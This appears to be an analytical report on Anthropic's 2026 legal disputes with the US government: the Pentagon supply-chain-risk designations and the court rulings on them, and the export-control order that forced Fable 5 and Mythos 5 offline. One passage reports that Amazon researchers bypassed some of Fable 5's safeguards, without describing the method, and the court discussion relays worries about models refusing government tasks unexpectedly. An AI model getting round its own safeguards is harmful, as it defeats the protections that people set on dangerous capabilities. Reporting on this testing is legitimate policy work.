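The argument for contracts is that they can limit government use now. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". If Anthropic is right, deleting the surveillance limit from the contract leaves no limit until Congress acts, which could take years. Even a contractual limit that is hard to enforce is better than none, and two parties can agree on one in days.

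These positions conflict only if private limits make public ones less likely, which could happen if legislators assumed the companies had dealt with the problem. So far the dispute seems to have had the opposite effect, at least on members of Congress such as Senator Warren, who began asking what the contracts allow.

GSA's clause partly supports Rosen's preference for open procedures. The agency published its drafts, took two rounds of comments and dropped the license for any lawful purpose. Hegseth imposed his version by memorandum, and Google accepted it in a private negotiation. But the companies that objected to GSA's first draft were largely protecting their own property and products. The draft contained no limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons, and GSA's revisions added none.

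## What have the courts decided?

Anthropic's two lawsuits concern how far the government may go in penalizing a supplier that rejects its terms. In August 2026, a district judge in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech. In September, a divided appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon had lawfully excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

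### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic had to bring two cases because only the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, and a supplier must petition that court within 60 days. Hegseth also used 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which doesn't limit review to that court, so Anthropic could challenge that designation in a district court. There it could also challenge two measures that went beyond both statutes: the president's order to every federal agency and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings between military contractors and the company.

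Congress enacted § 3252 in 2010 because it feared that a globalized technology industry had left the Pentagon's systems open to attack. Section 4713 is part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains. The D.C. Circuit's opinion, listed by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, sets out § 4713's requirements. The two laws are similar, but some of their differences affected the results.

| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
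|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The secretary of defense | The head of an agency |
| What it covers | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons | Information technology more generally |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | The same acts, plus extracting data or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
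| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and nothing less intrusive is reasonably available | The same |
| Warning to the supplier | No procedure for one | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| Where to sue | District court | D.C. Circuit only |

A company that openly builds a limit into its product hardly "subverts" a customer's system. It is easier to argue that the company "manipulates" how the product works, and § 4713 does not require the company to be an adversary.

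### The California judgment

On March 26, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California barred the agencies from carrying out the measures while the case continued. Its *Preliminary Injunction Order* restored the situation that existed before the president's post of February 27. The order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the Pentagon could keep moving to other suppliers as long as it did so lawfully.

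Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued her final decision on August 27. She decided the case without a trial because she found no real dispute about the important facts. Anthropic won four of its five claims, but some or all of them failed against several agencies because those agencies had done nothing or had taken only interim steps.

#### Retaliation

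The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for protected speech. In the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, a plaintiff claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected activity, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing, and that the activity was a "substantial motivating factor" in the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same anyway.

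The government argued that the case involved no speech, only a contract negotiation. Lin answered that people can speak about matters of public concern while they negotiate, citing *Janus* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated a public-sector union's bargaining over pay and benefits as such speech. Anthropic had explained privately and publicly why it wanted its two limits, and Lin held that the First Amendment protected those explanations.

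The government did not contest the second part of the test, so the argument was mostly about motive. Trump and Hegseth had both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took this to mean public pressure, because the private talks had been polite and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. The documents supporting the designation also included a complaint that the company had "opted to publicly spat" with the department.

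Lin did not believe a private refusal by Anthropic would have brought the same response. The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's limits for two years, and no document mentioned a supply chain risk until the press had reported the disagreement.

Lin also used the government's legal argument against it. Its lawyers had said that the Pentagon feared hidden changes to future models, whatever the contract allowed. Lin reasoned that, if so, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing. This is a good reason to doubt the lawyers' explanation, but it is weaker evidence of what motivated Hegseth in February, because his ultimatum offered to let Anthropic avoid the designation by signing.

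The government's strongest argument was that it had kept negotiating after Anthropic went public, which would be odd if it wanted to silence the company. Lin concluded that some officials were trading contract drafts while others prepared a public punishment, and that the Pentagon might well have made a quiet deal once the punishment was over.

#### Whether a contractor has weaker rights

The government has more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer than when it governs the public. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the case of a teacher dismissed for criticizing a school board, the Supreme Court weighed the employee's interest in speaking against the employer's interest in running its services. In 1996, the Court extended this test to independent contractors in a case brought by a Kansas trash hauler who had criticized county officials. A contractor that loses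 work because of its views can therefore sue, but the government may win by showing that its operational needs outweighed the contractor's interest in speaking.

Lin held that *Pickering* did not apply, because the government had gone far beyond its role as a customer. It had barred Anthropic from work with every federal agency and told private companies to stop dealing with it. Lin also regarded making a public example of Anthropic to influence other AI companies and defense contractors as governing rather than buying. At the July 30 hearing on these questions, the government's lawyer conceded that *Pickering* does not cover actions beyond keeping or ending a contract, according to Parloff's live blog, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

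Lin applied the balancing test anyway, and Anthropic won under that too. The president's order covered agencies with no national security role, and Hegseth's ban covered business unrelated to the military. The government's conduct also undercut its claim of danger. It had threatened to treat Claude as essential, kept seeking a deal after the designation, and was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos. When Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

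Because of this second ruling, an appeals court that thought *Pickering* did apply would also have to disagree with how she weighed the interests in order to reverse her.

#### Due process

The Fifth Amendment requires fair procedures before the government takes away certain rights. Under a rule known as "stigma-plus", an official's insult triggers this requirement only if the government damages a person's reputation and also removes some legal right or status. The Supreme Court found both in a 1971 case about a Wisconsin law that let officials post the names of excessive drinkers and ban shops from selling them liquor.

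Lin found that Anthropic met both conditions. The designation officially labeled the company an adversary of the United States and took away its right to compete for federal work. She relied heavily on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The Pentagon had listed Hesai as a "Chinese military company", and the appeals court held that the Pentagon should have given the company notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer in writing before listing it. The government can skip these steps if it shows a particular need for speed.

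The government replied that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration or sue afterwards. Lin thought a hearing beforehand could have prevented a mistake, because the Pentagon had based its risk assessment on a misunderstanding of what Anthropic could do to a deployed model. She also saw no emergency, since the Pentagon decides when to install a new version.

#### The meaning of "supply chain risk"

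The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, lets courts set aside actions that exceed an agency's powers, skip required steps or lack a reasoned explanation, and Lin found all three faults.

Michael's memorandum had argued that Anthropic's contract terms amounted to an "operational veto" and that this met the definition in § 3252. Lin read the definition as covering hidden acts such as planting malicious code, not a company openly stating its terms and losing the contract if the customer dislikes them. The government suggested that Anthropic might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way, but Lin found no explanation of why it would. Many technology suppliers could try to slip a harmful change into an update. If distrust of a stubborn supplier were enough, she wrote, the statute would place no real limit on the secretary.

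Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings was easier to decide, because the government conceded that no statute authorized it. The government asked Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant the ban literally. She declined, partly because the Pentagon could have enforced it quietly by denying further contracts to companies that ignored it.

The Pentagon had also skipped steps that Congress and its own regulations require:

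- Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record contains no discussion of any.
- He sent six identical letters to congressional committees without the explanation of alternatives that the law demands.
- The regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract.

Lin also ruled that the designation was arbitrary, meaning the Pentagon had not given a genuine and reasoned explanation for it. Michael's four-page memorandum is dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. The reasons then changed. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from updates.

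Another law forbids agencies from imposing sanctions without legal authority. Anthropic won its claim under this law against the Pentagon and eight other agencies that had cut it off, including the Treasury and the State Department. It lost against five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services, because the record did not show that their decisions were final.

#### The claim Anthropic lost

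Anthropic also argued that the president had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected this claim. The company had mentioned a few purchasing laws only in passing, and under Supreme Court precedent an allegation that a president exceeded his authority under a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim.

The loss made no difference to Anthropic because the same order failed as retaliation, but it could matter to the next company. Lin did not hold that presidents lack the power to stop agencies from buying a particular model, so a later order with a neutral explanation and no angry posts would be harder to challenge.

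#### The remedy

Lin canceled the designation and Hegseth's directive and permanently barred the agencies from carrying out the measures. The designation under the other statute still stood, according to *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026), a law firm's note to clients.

The government had asked the judge to return the § 3252 designation to the Pentagon for correction and leave it in force in the meantime, as the D.C. Circuit had done in *Hesai*. She refused because the faults went beyond procedure and the government had shown no harm from five months under the March injunction. She also denied a request to delay the permanent injunction by seven days. The agencies can still end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

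### The D.C. Circuit's refusal to suspend the exclusion

In Anthropic's second case, three judges, Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, declined on April 8 to suspend the § 4713 designation while they considered it. In a statement issued with the order, which appears in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket, they called the legal questions "novel and difficult", said that earlier cases offered little guidance on them, and did not address who was right.

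The judges instead compared the harm to each side. They accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, but said the amount was unclear. They cited Amodei's reassurance to customers and signs that the refusal had helped the business, such as his telling staff that Claude was second in the app store. They also said Anthropic had not shown that the designation had made it speak less.

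A suspension would have forced a military in the middle of an armed conflict to keep dealing with a supplier it no longer wanted. The judges thought judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI outweighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". But they agreed to hear the case quickly, and told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

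The California injunction did not allow Anthropic to resume Pentagon work because the § 4713 exclusion stayed in force throughout. The exclusion did not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers.

### The September ruling

At the hearing on May 19, Katsas and Rao seemed to favor the government. Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On September 25 they upheld the exclusion, with Henderson dissenting.

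#### Trust and the trained model

Katsas's majority opinion is based on what Anthropic does before it hands over a model. The company trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons, and to follow a "constitution", written principles about matters such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy. Anthropic says this training gives Claude values and something like a character.

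Katsas then noted that restrictions in Claude had, on more than one occasion, stopped it from doing what government users asked. He also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation under way abroad. Together, he wrote, these facts left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work as it needed, and gave "ample support" for finding a risk under § 4713. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted his description of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. In his view, the secretary was the right person to balance the risks of a new technology.

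This reasoning avoids the weakness that defeated the government's argument in California. Lin had shown that Anthropic could not interfere with a deployed model, but a model that learned to refuse during training can do so without any interference, and testing may miss this.

The majority's reasoning has a gap, though. The two disputed limits existed only in the contract, and the refusals at the CDC came from the commercial model. Any developer's model may refuse unexpectedly, including those the Pentagon has accepted, so the argument depends heavily on the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic.

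#### Speech

The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion was serious enough to count as retaliation, but it ruled against the company on whether its advocacy caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), a post by the law professor Eugene Volokh, reproduces this part of the opinion.

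Katsas relied on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a contract in July 2025 and tried to expand the relationship. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay in January 2026. It acted only after the talks failed and Anthropic rejected "all lawful uses".

He gave little weight to Hegseth's insults, writing that such language is rarely a sound basis for judging whether an official act is lawful. He read the post as essentially a complaint about the missing contract term, and concluded that the First Amendment did not require the Pentagon to continue a contract that it thought endangered national security.

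#### Notice

The majority also rejected the due process claim, finding that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair chance to object. Section 4713 allows an agency to act before giving notice when there is an urgent national security need, and Morse describes the ruling as approving an immediate exclusion on those grounds.

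The process was not especially prompt. Anthropic received a notice on March 4 but did not get the written determination until March 19, after it had sued. On June 4, when the exclusion had been in force for three months, the company told the court that it had received the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration, according to the docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

#### The dissent

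Henderson thought § 4713 did not authorize the exclusion. That was enough to decide the case in Anthropic's favor, so she did not reach the First Amendment question, as Reason notes. She had already sharply criticized Hegseth's decision at the May hearing.

A good textual argument supports a narrower reading of the statute. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. Here those items are sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction, all things that a hostile party does to a customer. Read that way, "otherwise manipulate" would not include a restriction that the supplier announces in advance. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), an advocacy group that supported Anthropic, told the court that the designation ignored the statute's plain meaning.

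The argument against this reading is that Congress chose "any person" and "manipulate" in 2018, even though § 3252 already contained "adversary" and "subvert". The different wording suggests that Congress wanted a broader law, but not necessarily one broad enough to cover an open disagreement over contract terms.

### Where the rulings conflict

| Question | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit | Do they conflict? |
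|---|---|---|---|
| Is Anthropic's public advocacy protected? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did its speech cause the penalty? | Yes | No, its refusal of the clause did | Yes |
| Did the Pentagon have to hear Anthropic first? | Yes, because there was no emergency | No, a chance to object afterwards was enough | Yes on the facts, though the statutes differ |
| Can open insistence on limits support a designation? | Not under § 3252 | Yes under § 4713, together with doubts about the model | Not directly, because the wording differs |
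| Were the government-wide order and the ban on commercial dealings lawful? | No | Not part of the case | No |
| Must the Pentagon buy Claude? | No | No | No |
| Can the government force a developer to remove its limits? | Not decided | Not decided | No |

The courts disagree most sharply over whether speech caused the designations. Hegseth issued both at the same time and for the same reasons, so it is hard to see how speech could have caused one and not the other. The judges read the same evidence differently. Lin emphasized that the Pentagon first threatened a designation after the dispute had reached the press. Katsas stressed that Anthropic's years of advocacy had brought no penalty until it refused the clause.

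The legal tests may partly explain the difference. Lin asked whether speech was a substantial factor and then required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech. In the passage that Volokh quotes, Katsas required Anthropic to prove that speech caused the exclusion. If officials had mixed motives, the company is more likely to win under Lin's test than under Katsas's.

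Mixed motives are also the most likely explanation. Given Hegseth's ultimatum, he probably would not have designated Anthropic if it had signed, so Katsas better explains why the Pentagon acted. But Anthropic's refusal does not explain why the government went so far as to bar the company from civilian agencies or tell contractors to end unrelated business with it. Lin's account explains those measures better.

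The courts also disagreed about the overseas operation. Katsas treated it as a dispute that left the Pentagon in doubt about Claude. Lin saw only a single question from an Anthropic employee, who took no further action.

Neither court had to decide whether the government can compel a developer to supply a model without its limits, because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act.

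Under the D.C. Circuit's approach, a contractor may criticize the government's policy, but the Pentagon may exclude it for rejecting a term the department considers essential to national security. To win a retaliation case, the contractor would have to show that the Pentagon would have treated it more leniently if it had refused the term without criticizing the policy. That is hard to prove unless another company did so and was not excluded, and such a refusal may never become public.

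### Whom the rulings bind

Lin's judgment protects Anthropic from the agencies she ruled against, but other judges may reject her reading of § 3252. The D.C. Circuit's reading of § 4713 in effect applies nationwide. The court's First Amendment reasoning binds only its own later panels and the federal district court in Washington, where companies often sue federal agencies. Courts elsewhere can still apply a test more like Lin's to other kinds of penalty.

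Together, the rulings let Anthropic sell to civilian agencies and do ordinary business with defense contractors, but keep it out of Pentagon work. They also give officials reason to use Section 4713 next time, because agencies outside the Pentagon can use it, its definition is wider, and the only court that can review an exclusion has already upheld one. An official who used it alone and avoided social media would probably face a much weaker lawsuit than the one Lin decided.

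### What other companies told the courts

Outsiders with an interest in a case can file friend-of-the-court briefs. In the D.C. Circuit, 15 groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic, and one person filed in support of the government. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, retired military leaders, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting as individuals.

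The Industry Trade Associations (2026), four technology groups including CCIA, also backed Anthropic. In the California case, associations representing government contractors had described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Their members had built Claude into products they sold to the government and had no clear guidance on what they had to remove. Some expected to redesign those products to keep their Pentagon contracts, and they feared that officials could treat them the same way as Anthropic without findings or a hearing.

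The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation argued that the government was using contracts to control conduct outside the contracts, and that this would destabilize markets. In California, 38 people who work on AI said the measures would discourage experts from publicly debating AI's dangers.

These groups have their own interests, and some of the harm they described came from Hegseth's ban on all dealings with Anthropic, which the California court has since blocked. The § 4713 exclusion affects fewer companies, though contractors still have to keep Claude out of their work for the Pentagon.

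The government's only supporter was Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who criticized Lin's ruling but agreed with her that the government cannot end a court's review just by citing "national security."

### The appeals

Anthropic's October 13 request for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit was still pending when Morse wrote about it on November 20. Under that court's rules, granting a rehearing normally cancels the panel's judgment. Even then, the exclusion would stay in force unless the full court suspended or overturned it.

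The government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency suspension. Both sides agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's final judgment has probably made that appeal pointless, since a permanent injunction has replaced the temporary one. It is unclear whether the government appealed the August judgment within the 60 days that federal rules allow. If it did, the Ninth Circuit could either adopt Katsas's view of why the Pentagon acted or reject it and create a split between appeals courts, which is one of the main reasons the Supreme Court takes a case.

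## Why did Anthropic comply when ordered to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

Anthropic went to court over the penalties for its February refusal, but it never challenged the June order to withdraw its two most capable models in court. When officials asked by telephone for the models to be withdrawn, Anthropic kept them running. Later that day it received a government letter ordering the withdrawal, and it switched the models off within five hours.

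### From launch to shutdown

In April, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected organizations, for use in repairing their own systems. On June 9 it released an updated version, Mythos 5, to a small number of these organizations. That day it also publicly released Fable 5, which is the same model with safeguards that block most cybersecurity work. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved it. The source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) made a weaker claim, that officials knew about the launch and did not object.

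Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading model, including those of other developers.

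According to Anthropic, at about 1 p.m. on June 12 officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Amodei joined three calls with senior officials, including Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He argued that the bypass was narrow and posed much less risk than one that defeated all the safeguards. Cai and Haslett (2026) reported in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* that the officials had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". The officials urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, but it did not.

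The two sides disagree about what Amodei said. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Amodei dismissed the risk and refused to fix the problem. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that the first call included a deadline but no details (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). These accounts are compatible if Amodei was willing to investigate but wanted to keep the models online in the meantime.

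Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a license before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By 10 p.m. Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone.

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by that Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Fortune (2026) reported that Tom Brown, a co-founder, later met Lutnick, and that officials said they would lift the restrictions once Anthropic had addressed their security concerns. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

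### How an order about foreigners affected everyone

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a license for certain exports. The Commerce Department can send one without public consultation, and it takes effect immediately. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order treated a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco like a user in Paris.

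Blocking users outside the United States would therefore not have been enough, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Business customers made this harder because, as Greenberg Traurig pointed out, many requests reach a model through other companies' internal tools and automated systems, which foreign employees may use without logging in to Anthropic's service. If Anthropic had kept the models available to users who seemed to be American, every mistake about a user's nationality could have been a violation.

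The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such controls could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and those of the listed organizations for Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer had to sort those users by nationality, which made a partial return possible.

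Lutnick cited two legal powers. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other applies when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that officials had never used these powers to require a license for every foreign person worldwide.

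It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the model stays on Anthropic's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had advised that remote use of software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

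Rozenshtein still found the order's legal basis plausible, unlike the supply chain risk designation's, because some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic therefore had serious arguments against the order, but it complied the same evening.

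### Compliance under protest

Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that night. The company said it was complying, then explained why it thought the order was wrong.

Anthropic first disputed the evidence. Officials had described their concern only verbally, and Anthropic believed that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what Amazon's report showed. It also said that before launch, government and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a method that worked broadly.

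Anthropic then warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". No developer knows how to build safeguards that nobody can bypass, so if one narrow bypass justifies a recall, officials could recall any model. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but it was right if the finding was as minor as it believed. If the finding was serious, the order would set a much narrower precedent.

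Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to stop a release. Two days before the order, Amodei had published an essay arguing for that power, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. He wanted outside testers to assess the danger first, and protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". In its June statement, Anthropic asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said this order did not meet those standards.

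Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress shared these concerns. On June 18 they wrote to Lutnick that the order might set a precedent for the whole AI sector. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), asked what standard he had applied, whether he had tested other models against it, and whether Anthropic had been given the evidence and a chance to fix the problem first.

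Anthropic's protest soon became milder. When reporters contacted the company after a customer sued over the order later in June, it referred them to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*.

### Was the order about security?

Anthropic supplied much of the government's case. The security researcher Peter Girnus said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and only safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos. If those safeguards failed, anyone with an account might have had the dangerous version. Officials could reverse a mistaken withdrawal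 but not an attack on a bank or a power grid.

Officials also had earlier reasons to distrust Anthropic. The government had approved 111 organizations to use Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that one was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was nonetheless pushing for export controls before Fable 5 came out. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that suspected Chinese access partly prompted the order, but Anthropic said the White House had not raised it during their talks about the bypass.

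The evidence that Amazon's finding was dangerous is much weaker. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including a Chinese one, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. It also says that the Commerce Department's own testing center examined Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. More than 100 cybersecurity and technology policy experts signed an open letter about the order, according to Fortune (2026), and many specialists thought the finding unlocked nothing that other models did not already offer.

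In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation, not on a phone call. When asked who did the analysis, he pointed to the same testing center, according to S&P Global (2026). If Anthropic has described the center's view of the original safeguards correctly, the order must have been based on other evidence or on a different judgment about how much risk to accept.

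Critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Other models faced no similar controls, and Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company. Officials also complained about Anthropic's manner. One said, "They screwed us", and a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude might end the dispute even if the safeguards remained imperfect (Axios' *They screwed us* (2026)), which would not have satisfied security officials whose concern was purely technical.

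But several facts make it less likely that officials planned to punish the company. The warning came from one of Anthropic's investors. The White House had been repairing relations with the company since the spring, and officials asked for a voluntary withdrawal before they issued the order. They lifted it after 18 days. They also asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6 that month. Officials most likely acted because Amazon's report alarmed them and they trusted Anthropic too little to wait for its explanation. Their distrust may have come partly from the Pentagon dispute, even if nobody meant the order as revenge.

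### February and June compared

| | February: the Pentagon's terms | June: the export control directive |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the demand | A proposed contract term | A binding legal order, after an informal request |
| Penalty for refusing | Lost contracts and a threatened designation | Civil and criminal penalties |
| Time to respond | Three days, after months of talks | 90 minutes for the request, and none for the order |
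| Principle at stake | Whether Anthropic would assist uses it objected to | Whether the government may stop a release, and by what process |
| Route to court | Refuse, then sue over the penalty | Obey, then sue over the order |

The form of the demand best explains why Anthropic complied. The evidence, the officials and the principle at stake did not change between the afternoon and the evening of June 12. Anthropic kept the models online while officials were asking it to withdraw them, and removed them once Lutnick had made it illegal to supply them to foreigners without a license.

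The kind of penalty matters more than its size. In February Anthropic risked losing billions of dollars, but it broke no law by refusing. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a willful violation of the June order could have brought a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic had also just filed confidentially to go public, and few investors would buy into a company openly violating export controls. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered Fable 5 through their cloud services, and they would probably have withdrawn it even if Anthropic had not.

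Anthropic's principles also made it easier to comply in June. If it had accepted the Pentagon's clause, it might have helped with surveillance it thought wrong. Withdrawing the models harmed its customers and revenue, but Anthropic could reverse the withdrawal, and it didn't have to take part in anything it thought wrong. Complying fitted Amodei's view that governments should be able to block a release, though not his view of how they should do it.

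Neither dispute shows what Anthropic would do if a binding order, such as one under the Defense Production Act, required it to assist with a use it considered wrong.

The short deadline probably explains the scale of the shutdown better than it explains why Anthropic obeyed. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have built nationality checks and kept serving Americans. But it kept complying for 18 days, long after it had time to reconsider.

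The prospects of a lawsuit may explain why Anthropic negotiated, but they don't explain why it complied, since it could have obeyed the order and sued. In March the company had won a court order 17 days after suing, so a lawsuit in June might have taken about as long as the talks did. It would also have been harder to win. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, one of the laws Anthropic had used successfully in California. The company would have had to show that Lutnick had exceeded his powers or violated the Constitution. In April, the D.C. Circuit had also refused to suspend a national security measure while it heard Anthropic's other case.

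One customer, Legion LegalTech, which had employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 to cancel the order. It argued, among other things, that Lutnick had no authority to issue it. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge ruled on Lutnick's authority.

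### What Anthropic agreed to

To get Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Fable 5 passes these to a less capable model. Anthropic accepted this drawback to fix a problem that it still considered minor.

Lutnick wrote in a June 30 letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks in the two models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). He reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments".

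Anthropic listed four commitments of its own the same day:

- It will give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
- It will quickly notify the government of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on threats before publishing them.
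- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Some of this was not new, since Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years and wanted common rules anyway. The promise of early access also doesn't cover every model. But the public has only the two sides' summaries. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, a commentary from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, notes that the specific terms remain undisclosed and that Anthropic now works under the threat of a second order.

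These terms set a larger precedent for Anthropic than the order did. The order covered two models for 18 days, while the commitments extend to models Anthropic has not yet built and have no announced end date. Testing before release had been voluntary, but if Anthropic now stops cooperating, Lutnick can treat that as a reason to restrict its models again. Lutnick also wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, although no law requires developers to get such approval.

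The order is the more important precedent for other developers, who did not make Anthropic's promises. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

Defying the order would hardly have prevented this, since a prosecution would have shown the government's power even more clearly. A lawsuit might have limited that power if Anthropic had won. Settling restored the company's models sooner and avoided the risk of a bad ruling, but it left the government free to use the same disputed authority again. This follows Galanter's logic for settling, except that leaving the question open also harms Anthropic's competitors.

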